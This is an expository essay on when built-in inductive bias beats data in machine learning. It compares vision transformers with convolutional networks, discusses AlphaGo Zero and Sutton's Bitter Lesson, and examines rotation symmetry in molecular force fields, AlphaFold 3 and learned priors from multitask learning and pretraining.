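The best-known test of a crossover compares convolutional networks with vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 196 patches and processes them like the words of a sentence. In each layer, a step called attention lets every patch collect information from all the others, in proportions that the network computes from the patches' contents. A patch can therefore use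 information from the far side of the image even in the first layer, where a convolutional unit cannot.

A vision transformer starts training with no information about which image patches are neighbours. It learns a list of numbers for each position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby positions had similar lists, and rows and columns were recognizable. Building in the two-dimensional layout brought no improvement. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) also recounts an earlier finding that transformers can learn convolutional filters if they have enough attention units. A transformer's bias is therefore weaker than a convolutional network's, but it still allows the model to learn convolution.

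Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained transformers on three collections and then measured their accuracy on ImageNet. JFT is Google's private collection of photographs.

| Transformer | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet (1.3M images) | On ImageNet-21k (14M) | On JFT (303M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.9% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
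| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | not trained | 85.1% | 88.0% |

Trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few points below ResNets (convolutional networks) of similar size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. The transformers overtook the ResNets when trained on the two larger collections. After JFT pretraining and some further tuning, the best transformer reached 88.55% accuracy, compared with 87.54% for the best ResNet, and used about a quarter of the computation.

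"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" compared transformers with ResNets, which have a stronger bias for images, by training both on random subsets of JFT. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair followed the same pattern. The paper concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

These results are weaker evidence about convolution than they seem. Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately used the same training settings for every subset, with no extra regularization for the small ones, which put whichever network overfitted more at a disadvantage. The only convolutional networks in the comparison were ResNets, a design already several years old.

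### Better training on the same images

Within months, Touvron, Cord and colleagues shifted the point at which the weaker bias overtakes the stronger one, without adding any images (*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020). They kept the design of the 86-million-parameter transformer, trained it on ImageNet alone, and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%.

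Most of their changes were forms of data augmentation. They blended pairs of photographs together with their labels, pasted pieces of one photograph into another, erased random rectangles, and put several altered copies of each photograph into a batch. Without the repeated copies, accuracy before the final fine-tuning fell from 81.8% to 76.5%. Without blending and pasting, it fell to 75.8%. Each alteration builds in an assumption about how the label should change, so part of the bias moved from the architecture into the training data.

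The best convolutional networks were still slightly ahead. Touvron and colleagues then added distillation, training the transformer to also reproduce the answers of a teacher, a convolutional network already trained on the same images. With distillation and a longer training run, the transformer reached 85.2%, a point more than the same design had reached after pretraining on 303 million images.

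*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* suggests that its transformer inherited some of its convolutional teacher's inductive bias. After distillation, the transformer disagreed with the teacher on 10.2% of images instead of 13.3%, but copying any teacher would reduce disagreement. Swapping teachers gives better evidence. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, whereas a convolutional teacher with 80.0% produced one with 82.7%. The convolutional teacher may also have helped more because a teacher with the same design and training images as its student makes similar mistakes, so it has less to add.

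The improved recipe also worked on a much smaller dataset. Trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 without pretraining, the convolutional network reached 98.0% accuracy, the plain transformer 97.5% and the distilled transformer 98.5%. Touvron and colleagues trained for up to 7,200 passes over the data to reach these results.

*A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) reports a broader estimate by Steiner and co-authors, who found that carefully tuned augmentation and regularization generally let a vision transformer reach the same accuracy with a tenth of the data. In the example above, that would turn 100/n into 10/n, and the strong bias would have no advantage at any sample size. In practice the transformer's relative gain is smaller, because convolutional networks also benefit from better training. Touvron and colleagues had to retrain their convolutional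 teachers with a similar recipe, which improved them.

### Convolution with billions of images

If convolution were a slightly wrong assumption, like the one with the 0.02 penalty in the example, convolutional networks should stop improving once data become plentiful. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found no sign of this in modernized convolutional networks. After pretraining on a large dataset, they matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size, which restrict attention to local windows.

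In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared their performance with published results for transformers.

| Network | Type | Pretraining computation (thousand chip-core hours) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
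| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

With repeated augmentation, the convolutional network reached 90.4%. This matched the transformers, but the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The transformers had trained on a 3-billion-image version of the collection, Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' computation from speed tests, and the NFNets were optimized for the chip used. Still, error on held-out images kept falling along a steady trend as computation grew. If convolution imposed a minimum error, that decline should have slowed. The crossing that Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw between 9 and 90 million images therefore probably came more from old ResNets and unequal tuning than from convolution.

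*CoAtNet* (2021) combines convolution and attention in one network. It matched the best purely convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, and reached 90.88% ImageNet accuracy after pretraining on 3 billion images.

### Small datasets in 2025 and 2026

Some papers still repeat the 2020 rule that transformers lose on small datasets and win on large ones. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which covers object detection in remote-sensing images, and *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) both cite the original vision-transformer paper for it. Smith and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that transformers win on large datasets.

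The half about small datasets has held up better, particularly in medicine. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on detecting leukemia from blood-cell images, reviews earlier comparisons and finds that compact transformers consistently do worse than fine-tuned convolutional networks on small and moderate medical datasets. In one of these comparisons, on cervical cells, no patient had images in both the training and the test set. According to the review, convolutional networks do better when data are scarce and the distinguishing feature is local, such as the shape of a cell, while transformers do better when data are abundant and the wider context matters. The better choice therefore depends on how well the architecture fits the problem as well as on sample size.

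These convolutional networks had already learned from other images before they were fine-tuned, so the results don't isolate what convolution contributes. With enough pretraining, transformers can outperform convolutional networks even when the final task has few examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested networks pretrained on JFT on 19 tasks with 1,000 training examples each, and the largest transformer averaged 77.6% against 76.3% for the largest ResNet. But on the medical and satellite tasks, the top two models scored about the same.

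*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compares a custom transformer with foundation models on small image patches showing single cells. Foundation models are large networks that others have pretrained on broad collections. With few training images, the transformer did not beat the foundation models, but with many it beat all of them. The paper attributes this to the transformer keeping fine detail and avoiding convolution's strong assumption about shifts. A foundation model's advantage on a small sample comes largely from its earlier training, so the bias that was overtaken here was mostly learned.

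### Learning the shift rule from data

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured shift equivariance in 410 trained image classifiers. They measured how much a network's output deviates from the correct response when the image shifts by a tiny amount. Many transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks, although one would expect the opposite. More accurate networks were more equivariant, and convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly.

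Gruver and colleagues trace this to aliasing, the error that occurs when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the detail in an image. A row of 16 pixels cannot show 12 stripes, so they look like 4. If the real stripes move a quarter of a pixel to the right, the 4 false ones move three quarters of a pixel to the left. Convolutional networks create such false patterns whenever they shrink an image, and the activation functions in both kinds of network create them too. In theory, convolution guarantees equivariance only for shifts by whole pixels.

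More training images, larger networks and better training recipes all reduced the shift error by more than an architectural fix for aliasing did. Gruver and colleagues also tested rotation, which ordinary convolution does not build in. They fine-tuned a transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Its error was 1.14%, lower than four of six networks designed to handle rotation, though the best of the six reached 0.68%.

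A network needs training examples to learn a symmetry, and the classifiers in this study were trained for ImageNet, with over a million photographs. All the networks were less equivariant on new photographs than on training ones, and even less equivariant on medical images, but convolutional networks had a similar gap. Gruver and colleagues still expect explicit constraints to be very valuable where a symmetry is exact, as with the rotation of molecules.

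### Is the bitter lesson about data?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes the broadest claim that weak biases win. He argues that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, which always helps at first but in the long run "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and that breakthroughs come instead from search and learning, general methods that can use more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

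Sutton's argument relies on the falling cost of computing. He mentions the size of training sets only once, in passing, when he discusses speech recognition. His first example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by searching enormous numbers of positions and involved little learning. The crossover he describes therefore happens as computation grows. Cheaper computing does not give a hospital with 300 scans any more of them. It helps the hospital only as far as computation can substitute for examples, for instance by averaging many networks, as in the Slowrun competition.

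Smith and colleagues write that their convolutional result "reinforces the bitter lesson", and they say that both computation and data matter. Their result supports the view that scale matters more than the choice between two sensible designs. But it counts against the claim that methods with built-in knowledge plateau, because convolution is built-in knowledge and their convolutional networks were still improving at 4 billion images. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems retained, yet he advises against building in simple ideas about space or symmetry.

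### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Sutton's most striking evidence comes from Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. Its policy network was first trained on 29.4 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. Its value network learned to predict the winner from a position.

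When the value network trained on the human games, it memorized their results. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, and all positions in a game share one result, so the effective sample for learning to predict results was far smaller than 29.4 million. DeepMind then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Training on these independent examples nearly eliminated the overfitting without a stronger bias, with errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

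AlphaGo's designers also decided against a hard constraint. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, and earlier programs had built this symmetry into their convolutional filters. Silver and colleagues report that this may help small networks but hurts larger ones, because it stops intermediate filters from recognizing particular asymmetric patterns. They added rotated and reflected copies of the positions instead. The symmetry holds for whole positions, so imposing it on every intermediate filter was a stronger constraint than the rules of Go justify.

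In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random play and used no human games. Before each move it explored 1,600 continuations, and its network learned to predict the move the search selected and the winner of the game.

| Program | Human games | Games of self-play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 160,000 | 30 million for the value network, about 1.3 million for the policy network | beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
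| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | none | 4.9 million | beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | none | 29 million | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The figure of 1.3 million is about 10,000 batches times 128 games per batch, numbers given in a passage of the first AlphaGo paper quoted in a Go forum thread called *Paper discussion*.

DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, a closer comparison over a longer run. Master had the same network design and learning method, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features.

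David Silver, who led the work, drew a different conclusion from Sutton's. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes him as saying that "algorithms matter much more" than big data and massive computation, and notes that AlphaGo Zero used 4 processors and 4.9 million games, while an earlier version used 48 processors and 30 million games. Better design certainly contributed. In DeepMind's own tests, using a newer type of convolutional network and merging two networks into one each added about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four.

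But this comparison of resources is misleading, because the processor counts are for playing a match and AlphaGo's 30 million games involved no search. If games were about equally long and each simulated continuation took one evaluation of the network, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games took roughly 260 times as many evaluations as AlphaGo's 30 million. AlphaGo Zero used far more computation on each game, which fits Sutton's argument better than Silver's remark suggests.

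AlphaGo Zero also had built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the complete rules and scoring, a convolutional network matched to the 19 × 19 grid, and the rotations and reflections of the board. All of this is true of Go by definition, so it doesn't limit how low the error can go. They removed human judgement about good play, which is useful but fallible. According to the crossover arithmetic, a weaker bias should overtake this kind.

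Go is also unusual because its rules let a computer generate as many correctly scored games as it has time to play, so the sample grows as computing gets cheaper. No program can produce new patients with correct diagnoses in the same way, so medicine may never have enough examples for a weaker bias to overtake a stronger one.

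## Does built-in symmetry still help when data are plentiful?

By the crossover arithmetic, a strong bias keeps its advantage at every sample size if its assumption is exactly true. The symmetries of physics are the best candidates for such assumptions. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it, so building this rule into a network excludes no correct answer. Yet several prominent molecular models have dropped built-in rotation symmetry in favor of ordinary networks trained on randomly rotated copies of the data. Whether this is a good choice depends on how much data or computation the symmetry saves, and on whether the saving grows with scale.

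### One example that counts as eight

A symmetry group G is a set of transformations that leave the right answer unchanged, and |G| is the number of transformations in it, including the one that does nothing. For a square board, |G| is 8 because there are four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip.

There are about 33.6 million black-and-white patterns on a 5 × 5 grid, and a learner that assumes nothing has to find a label for each of them. If rotating or reflecting a pattern never changes its label, a learner with that symmetry built in needs only one label for each family of equivalent patterns. There are 4.2 million families, so it needs about an eighth as many labels. On a 3 × 3 grid, the saving is only fivefold (512 patterns in 102 families), because many of the patterns are unchanged by some rotation or reflection and so have fewer than eight distinct versions. No pattern has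 more than eight, the size of the symmetry group, so the saving can't exceed eightfold on a grid of any size.

In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) proved that when targets are smooth and labels are noisy, building in invariance to a finite group G reduces the error as much as a sample |G| times larger would. Up to a constant factor, no other method can guarantee a better rate. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches this factor as the sample grows.

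Rotations in three dimensions form an infinite group, so their benefit can't be described as multiplying the sample size by |G|. Tahmasebi and Jegelka showed that a continuous symmetry instead lowers d in the classical rate for a target with s derivatives, n^(−2s/(2s + d)), to the number of dimensions that remain once the symmetry is taken out. It also improves a constant factor.

Three atoms have nine coordinates. Measuring positions from their centre leaves six dimensions, and ignoring orientation leaves three, which correspond to the distances between the atoms. For a target with smoothness s = 4, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 56 times as much data in six dimensions and 24 times as much in three. For 20 atoms, ignoring orientation only reduces the dimensions from 57 to 54, and even for a very smooth target with s = 30, the exponent rises only from 0.513 to 0.526. This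 theory therefore predicts that, for all but the smallest molecules, rotation symmetry changes the constant but barely changes the exponent.

### A controlled test

These theorems cover kernel regression, and few people had checked whether trained networks follow the |G| rule. Adly (2026) tested the rule in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, using an artificial task with a known symmetry. Each input is a point on a flat ring divided into n petals with equally wide gaps between them. The label marks whether the point lies in a petal, and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. Rotating the ring by 1/n of a full turn leaves the pattern unchanged, so the symmetry group has n members. Adly varied n from 1 to 12.

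Each network had 1,185 weights. The symmetric network processed every point n times, once for each rotation, and averaged the outputs. Training set sizes doubled from 50 to 6,400 examples, and Adly recorded the smallest size at which at least three of five training runs reached 80% accuracy.

More petals make the task harder for every network, so Adly measured the ratio of the number of examples an ordinary network needs to the number the symmetric one needs. In theory, this ratio doubles whenever the number of petals doubles, which Adly calls a rate of 1.0. The measured rate was 1.28. With 12 petals, the ordinary network needed 6,400 examples and the symmetric one 400, a ratio of 16 where the theory predicts 12.

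Adly describes the study as exploratory, and the figure of 1.28 is fragile. The ratio became the main measure only after a first analysis proved unable to test the prediction. The simplest interval around the estimate runs from 0.92 to 2.05, but it ignores variation between training runs. A stricter interval, from a rerun with new random seeds, runs from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. Another rerun, with more closely spaced sample sizes, gave −0.82, with an interval too wide to determine the sign. The rate also fell from about 0.96 to 0.14 as the accuracy target rose from 70% to 85%.

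Adly's control experiments help show whether the amount of bias matters or how well it fits the problem. One network averaged over the same number of rotations as the network with the correct symmetry, but rotated by 0.7 times the correct angle. It needed more examples than a network with no constraint, and its disadvantage grew with n (at a rate of −0.77). The interval for that rate includes zero, so this only suggests that a wrong symmetry is worse than none. The comparison with the correct symmetry is firmer, because the interval for the difference between the two rates, 0.79 to 3.26, excludes zero. Adly also tried weight decay, set to restrict the network about as much as the averaging does, but it saved no examples.

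The last control was a network trained with augmentation, on all n rotated copies of each point. In the main run, it used a single copy at test time and never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals. When it averaged over the rotated copies at test time, its results exactly matched the symmetric network's.

The augmented network was bound to match the symmetric network because Adly averaged its outputs during training before comparing them with the label, which is the same computation the symmetric network performs. The augmented network failed without averaging because it was trained only to make the average correct. This failure is poor evidence against ordinary augmentation, which compares the output for each copy with the label separately.

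Averaging over rotations reduces the number of examples a network needs but saves little computation. With 12 petals, the theory predicts that the symmetric network needs a twelfth of the examples, but it must process each one 12 times.

### Forces on atoms

Chemists use force fields to simulate how molecules move. A force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. Its training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which take so much computation that needing fewer examples is a big advantage.

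Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2022) introduced a force field called NequIP in *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials*. Most earlier networks that respected rotations used only numbers that rotation leaves unchanged, such as the distances between atoms. NequIP also uses internal features that have a direction and turn with the molecule. Batzner and colleagues trained it on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. For liquid water, NequIP's typical force error was 11.6 meV/Å, against 40.4 for DeepMD. DeepMD predicted energies more accurately, and its energy errors on ice were less than a third of NequIP's.

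Symmetry accounts for only part of the thousandfold reduction in training data, because the two networks differ in many other ways. The sample of 133 structures is also larger than it seems, because each structure supplies many labels. A structure with 83 atoms gives 249 force components and one energy.

Batzner and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching off NequIP's directional features, leaving a network that still respected rotations but used only numbers that rotation doesn't change. On aspirin, with 1,000 training and validation structures, this network's force error was 42.2 meV/Å, compared with 12.6 for a version with vectors and 8.2 for one with more complex directional features. On water, with 10 to 1,000 structures, the directional versions had lower errors at every sample size, and their errors also fell faster as data grew. The faster fall surprised the researchers,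 since a better method usually shifts a learning curve down without making it steeper. Both kinds of network obeyed the symmetry, so the gain came from the richer representation of direction that the symmetry makes possible.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) studied the slopes at a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network, each in a range of sizes, for one pass through 34 million molecules and fitted power laws to the error. The table gives the exponents for data, network size and computation. A larger exponent means that the error falls faster.

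| Network | Treatment of rotation | Data | Extra data to halve the error | Size | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | unchanging distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| eSEN | complex directional features | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.82 | 0.40 |

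Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry matters more as models grow, and that developers should not rely on networks learning it from data. The ranking also held when they measured training time on identical hardware.

Symmetry alone cannot explain the table, though. The data exponent rises by 0.08 from the model with no symmetry to EGNN, and by 0.36 from EGNN to eSEN, even though EGNN and eSEN both respect rotations exactly. GemNet-OC has a higher exponent than EGNN without using any directional features, perhaps because it considers four atoms at a time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that the gain is too large for the usual explanation, because rotations account for only three of the roughly 3m coordinates of a molecule with m atoms.

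They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through the training objective, by requiring it to predict the correct answers for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule as well as the original. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell, leaving the exponent for computation at 0.14. Each molecule now required six times as much computation, which at that exponent means an error about 29% higher for the same total computation. The added requirement was in effect a form of augmentation, and it could add little when the network was training on 34 million molecules, each seen once.

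Augmentation helped when data were scarce. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1% of the molecules, it began to overfit and its error stopped following the power law. Adding rotated copies restored the power law with the original exponent, as if the copies were fresh data. But eSEN still followed its steeper power law on the same small sample, so its lead kept growing with computation.

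### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, reached a different result on a simulated physics task. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that has built-in symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts. Each network was given several rigid objects at two moments as they fell and collided, and predicted where they would be next. Both networks also had the objects' rigidity built in, since their outputs could only move each object as a whole.

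Given the same amount of computation, the equivariant transformer learned far more from small samples than the ordinary one. But when the ordinary transformer made thousands of passes over a small dataset, with new random rotations each time, it became equally data-efficient. So a developer with few examples can replace built-in symmetry with data augmentation and many training passes.

With nearly unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had roughly half the loss of the ordinary network at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents relating loss to computation were 0.268 for the ordinary network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, and they could be equal given their uncertainty. Symmetry seems to have changed the constant but not the exponent.

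The fitted laws agree with those of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh about data but not about network size.

| Transformer | Data | Size | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.379 | 0.909 | 0.268 |
| Equivariant | 0.734 | 0.348 | 0.236 |

In both studies, the most symmetric network had a data exponent about twice that of the ordinary one. The computation a training run needs is proportional to the size of the network times the amount of data, so with size exponent α and data exponent β, the best exponent for computation is

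αβ / (α + β)

The equivariant transformer's loss fell quickly with more data but slowly as the network grew, so its steep data exponent gave it no advantage in this formula. In the force-field study, the exponents for data and network size rose together.

### A constant or an exponent

A developer deciding whether to build in a symmetry must weigh the gain against a fixed overhead. Equivariant layers use specialized operations that are poorly suited to standard chips. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, add that these layers can be hard to train at scale and take researchers' time to develop and debug.

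If symmetry changes only the constant, its overhead can cancel the gain at every scale. Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to reach half the loss, whatever the budget. They also report that two models with equal operation counts could differ tenfold in training time. If the equivariant network were ten times slower, it would lose most of its advantage at every scale. The simpler network with augmentation might then be the sensible choice.

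If symmetry improves the exponent relating error to computation, a fixed overhead only delays the point at which the symmetric network becomes more accurate. With the force-field exponents, a thousandfold increase in computation divides the unconstrained network's error by 2.7 and the symmetric eSEN's by 16, so the ratio between their errors grows about sixfold with each such increase. On this evidence, large projects have a strong reason to keep symmetry, though small ones could do without it.

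That reverses the usual belief that strong bias helps most when data are scarce. Lippmann and Hamprecht report some direct support for the reversal. In recent experiments, networks that give each atom its own frame of reference, computed from its neighbours, improved faster with more data than networks trained on rotated copies, although the latter could be more accurate with small samples.

Neither study settles which case is typical. Brehmer and colleagues tested one task and two families of network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only models that fit on one graphics processor, and they left out plain transformers because these trained unstably. Their unconstrained network may therefore represent ordinary networks poorly. The data exponents are more consistent evidence, and they matter most in fields such as quantum chemistry, where producing an example can take more computation than training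 on it.

### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of a developer dropping symmetry. AlphaFold 2 gave every amino acid its own frame of reference and built rotation symmetry into the part of the network that produced the final structure. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced that part with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The new module worked directly on the coordinates and no longer had rotation symmetry built in. Instead, the researchers rotated and shifted each structure at random during training.

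AlphaFold 3's developers found that the network did not need built-in symmetry and left it out for simplicity. They had already seen that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. The old design was also awkward for the drugs, ions and nucleic acids that AlphaFold 3 had to handle, because its frames were defined for amino acids. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on proteins as well.

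This shows that a leading system can do without the constraint, but not how much the constraint helps. AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in most of its major components, and Abramson and colleagues report no version that differs only in symmetry. They also trained it partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a descendant of AlphaFold 2, to stop it from predicting false structure in disordered regions. This training may also have passed on some of the older network's bias, as a convolutional teacher seems to have done for vision transformers.

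Other developers have followed, and *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several recent transformers for molecules and materials that rely on augmentation, which performs about as well as built-in symmetry in these settings with simpler code and less computation. It notes that these tasks involve only a limited set of symmetries, including rotations, which transformers learn efficiently. Augmentation might work less well for a larger group of symmetries. Even the ordinary networks in the studies above have one very large symmetry built in, since reordering the list of atoms or objects does not change their predictions. Ten atoms have 3.6 million orderings, far too many to cover with augmented copies.

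### When the symmetry is only approximate

Data can favour particular orientations even when the underlying law of nature does not. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) presents a measure of how strongly a dataset does this and finds high values in every benchmark tested. An ordinary network can then be accurate on test data with the usual orientations but fail on rotated inputs, so standard test scores may understate the value of built-in symmetry. Orientation can also be a useful clue, which a symmetric network cannot use. However, augmenting the training data with rotations clearly lowered test performance on only one benchmark, the 3D shape collection ModelNet40.

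A designer can sometimes restore an exact symmetry by giving the network whatever breaks it as an input. For example, gravity breaks rotational symmetry because it pulls objects in one direction. Brehmer and colleagues made the direction of gravity an input and rotated it along with the scene, which made the symmetry exact. This works only if the designer knows what breaks the symmetry and can measure it.

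Where that is impossible, a soft bias is the natural choice. Wilson, Marc Finzi and Gregory Benton proposed one in 2021, called residual pathway priors. Each layer of the network is the sum of an equivariant part and an unconstrained part. The prior favors small weights in the unconstrained part, which in practice means giving them much stronger weight decay. If the symmetry holds, the equivariant part produces nearly all of the layer's output. Where the symmetry fails, the data can outweigh this penalty and the unconstrained part can learn the departure.

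Suppose a walking robot's left and right legs are nearly identical, so that symmetry requires two weights to be equal. Let the prior allow each weight to differ from their shared value by about 0.1, and let each example measure the weight with a random error of about 1. After n examples, the network keeps a fraction

0.01n / (1 + 0.01n)

of the difference that the data indicate. That is 9% after 10 examples, 50% after 100 and 99% after 10,000. As with the penalized polynomial, the bias itself never changes.

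Finzi and colleagues applied residual pathway priors to simulated robots, whose symmetry is broken by contact with the ground and by rewards for moving in one direction. The method did at least as well as a hard constraint, in line with the experiments that Wilson cites. However, each layer computes both an equivariant part and an unconstrained part, so the method keeps the slow equivariant operations that led developers to drop built-in symmetry. It is also unknown whether a soft symmetry preserves the steep data exponents of the force-field study. The penalty that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried did not preserve them, but it acted only on the outputs of an ordinary network, whereas a residual pathway prior keeps equivariant features inside every layer.

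## Can the bias be learned from other data instead of built by hand?

A chemist can write down the symmetry of a molecule, but nobody can do the same for a table of hospital records. When a designer has no reliable assumption to build in, a learner may still get one from other tasks. For example, learning the parity of 3 inputs out of 100 takes 22 examples, or 12 if an expert names 10 inputs that might matter. If a learner faces many such problems in turn, and the relevant inputs always come from the same 10, it can solve each problem with 22 examples and keep a list of the inputs that mattered. After 13 problems, the list is complete with a probability of about 90%, and each later problem then takes only 12 examples. The learner has worked out the expert's hint from 286 examples of other problems. Inductive bias acquired this way is called a learned prior.

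### Choosing a hypothesis space from many tasks

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) turned this idea into a theory. Ordinary learning theory takes the hypothesis space as given. Baxter gives the learner a family of hypothesis spaces and an environment, which is a source of related tasks. In face recognition, for example, each task could be to tell one person's face from all others. The learner draws T tasks and gets n examples of each. It scores each hypothesis space by finding the hypothesis in it that best fits each task and averaging the T training errors. It then uses the space with the lowest average for every later task.

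Baxter proved that if T and n are both large enough, a hypothesis space that scores well will also contain good hypotheses for new tasks from the same environment. The guarantee covers only the average error over tasks. If the best hypotheses in a space have an average error of 0.05, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

The theory is most concrete for neural networks that share all their layers except the last. The shared layers have W weights and turn each input into k features, and each task combines the features with its own k + 1 weights. The number of examples needed per task then grows in proportion to

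k + W/T

apart from factors that depend on the required accuracy. The term k is what a task would need if the right features were already known. The term W/T is its share of the cost of finding them, which all T tasks split between them. With 10 features and 1,000 shared weights, and ignoring constants, the formula gives these numbers:

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
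|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 |

Learning 100 tasks separately would take 101,000 examples, about 50 times as many as learning them together. If there are no shared weights to learn, W is 0 and adding tasks does not reduce the number of examples needed per task. Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for networks whose units output one of two values, so the reduction is not just the result of a loose upper bound.

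A new task needs only about 10 examples once the features are fixed. But features learned from too few tasks may fit only the peculiarities of those tasks, and Baxter's guarantee that the features will suit new tasks requires a number of training tasks proportional to W, or about 1,000 here. Fewer are probably enough. Baxter describes an earlier experiment with Peter Bartlett in which a network with several hundred thousand feature weights was trained on 400 Japanese characters, and the features it learned were good enough to classify some 2,600 others.

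Someone still has to choose the family of hypothesis spaces, a choice that Baxter calls the hyper-bias. If no space in the family suits the environment, no number of tasks will help. Baxter argues that the hyper-bias is often much easier to choose than the bias itself. A designer must assume that a small set of useful features exists, but need not know what they are.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

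The usual way to learn a bias today is to pretrain a network on a large source collection, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a small target dataset. The source often needs no human labels, since a network can learn by predicting hidden parts of its input. According to *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, networks pretrained on large, varied collections can often match specialized models after fine-tuning on fewer labelled examples.

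A simplified calculation shows how many examples pretraining can replace. Suppose each target example measures one weight with a random error of typical size σ, and the pretrained value of that weight is off by a typical amount δ. Combining the two sources of information in the best proportion leaves an expected squared error of

σ² / (n + σ²/δ²)

The pretrained value is therefore worth σ²/δ² extra examples. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 100 examples. A learner with 50 target examples has a third of the error it would have without pretraining, while one with 10,000 has only about 1% less error. Real networks are more complicated, because their weights interact and fine-tuning also changes their features. Still, the study of cell images described earlier fits the pattern, since pretrained models fell behind only when training images were plentiful.

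If the source has nothing to do with the target, the pretrained value may be off by 1.4 instead of 0.1, and it is then worth half an example. This does little harm if the learner gives the source a suitably small weight. A learner still set up for an error of 0.1 will stay too close to the wrong value. After 50 examples its squared error is about 0.87, compared with 0.02 for a learner that ignores the source. With 10,000 examples, the same mistake adds far less error, because the data outweigh the pretrained value.

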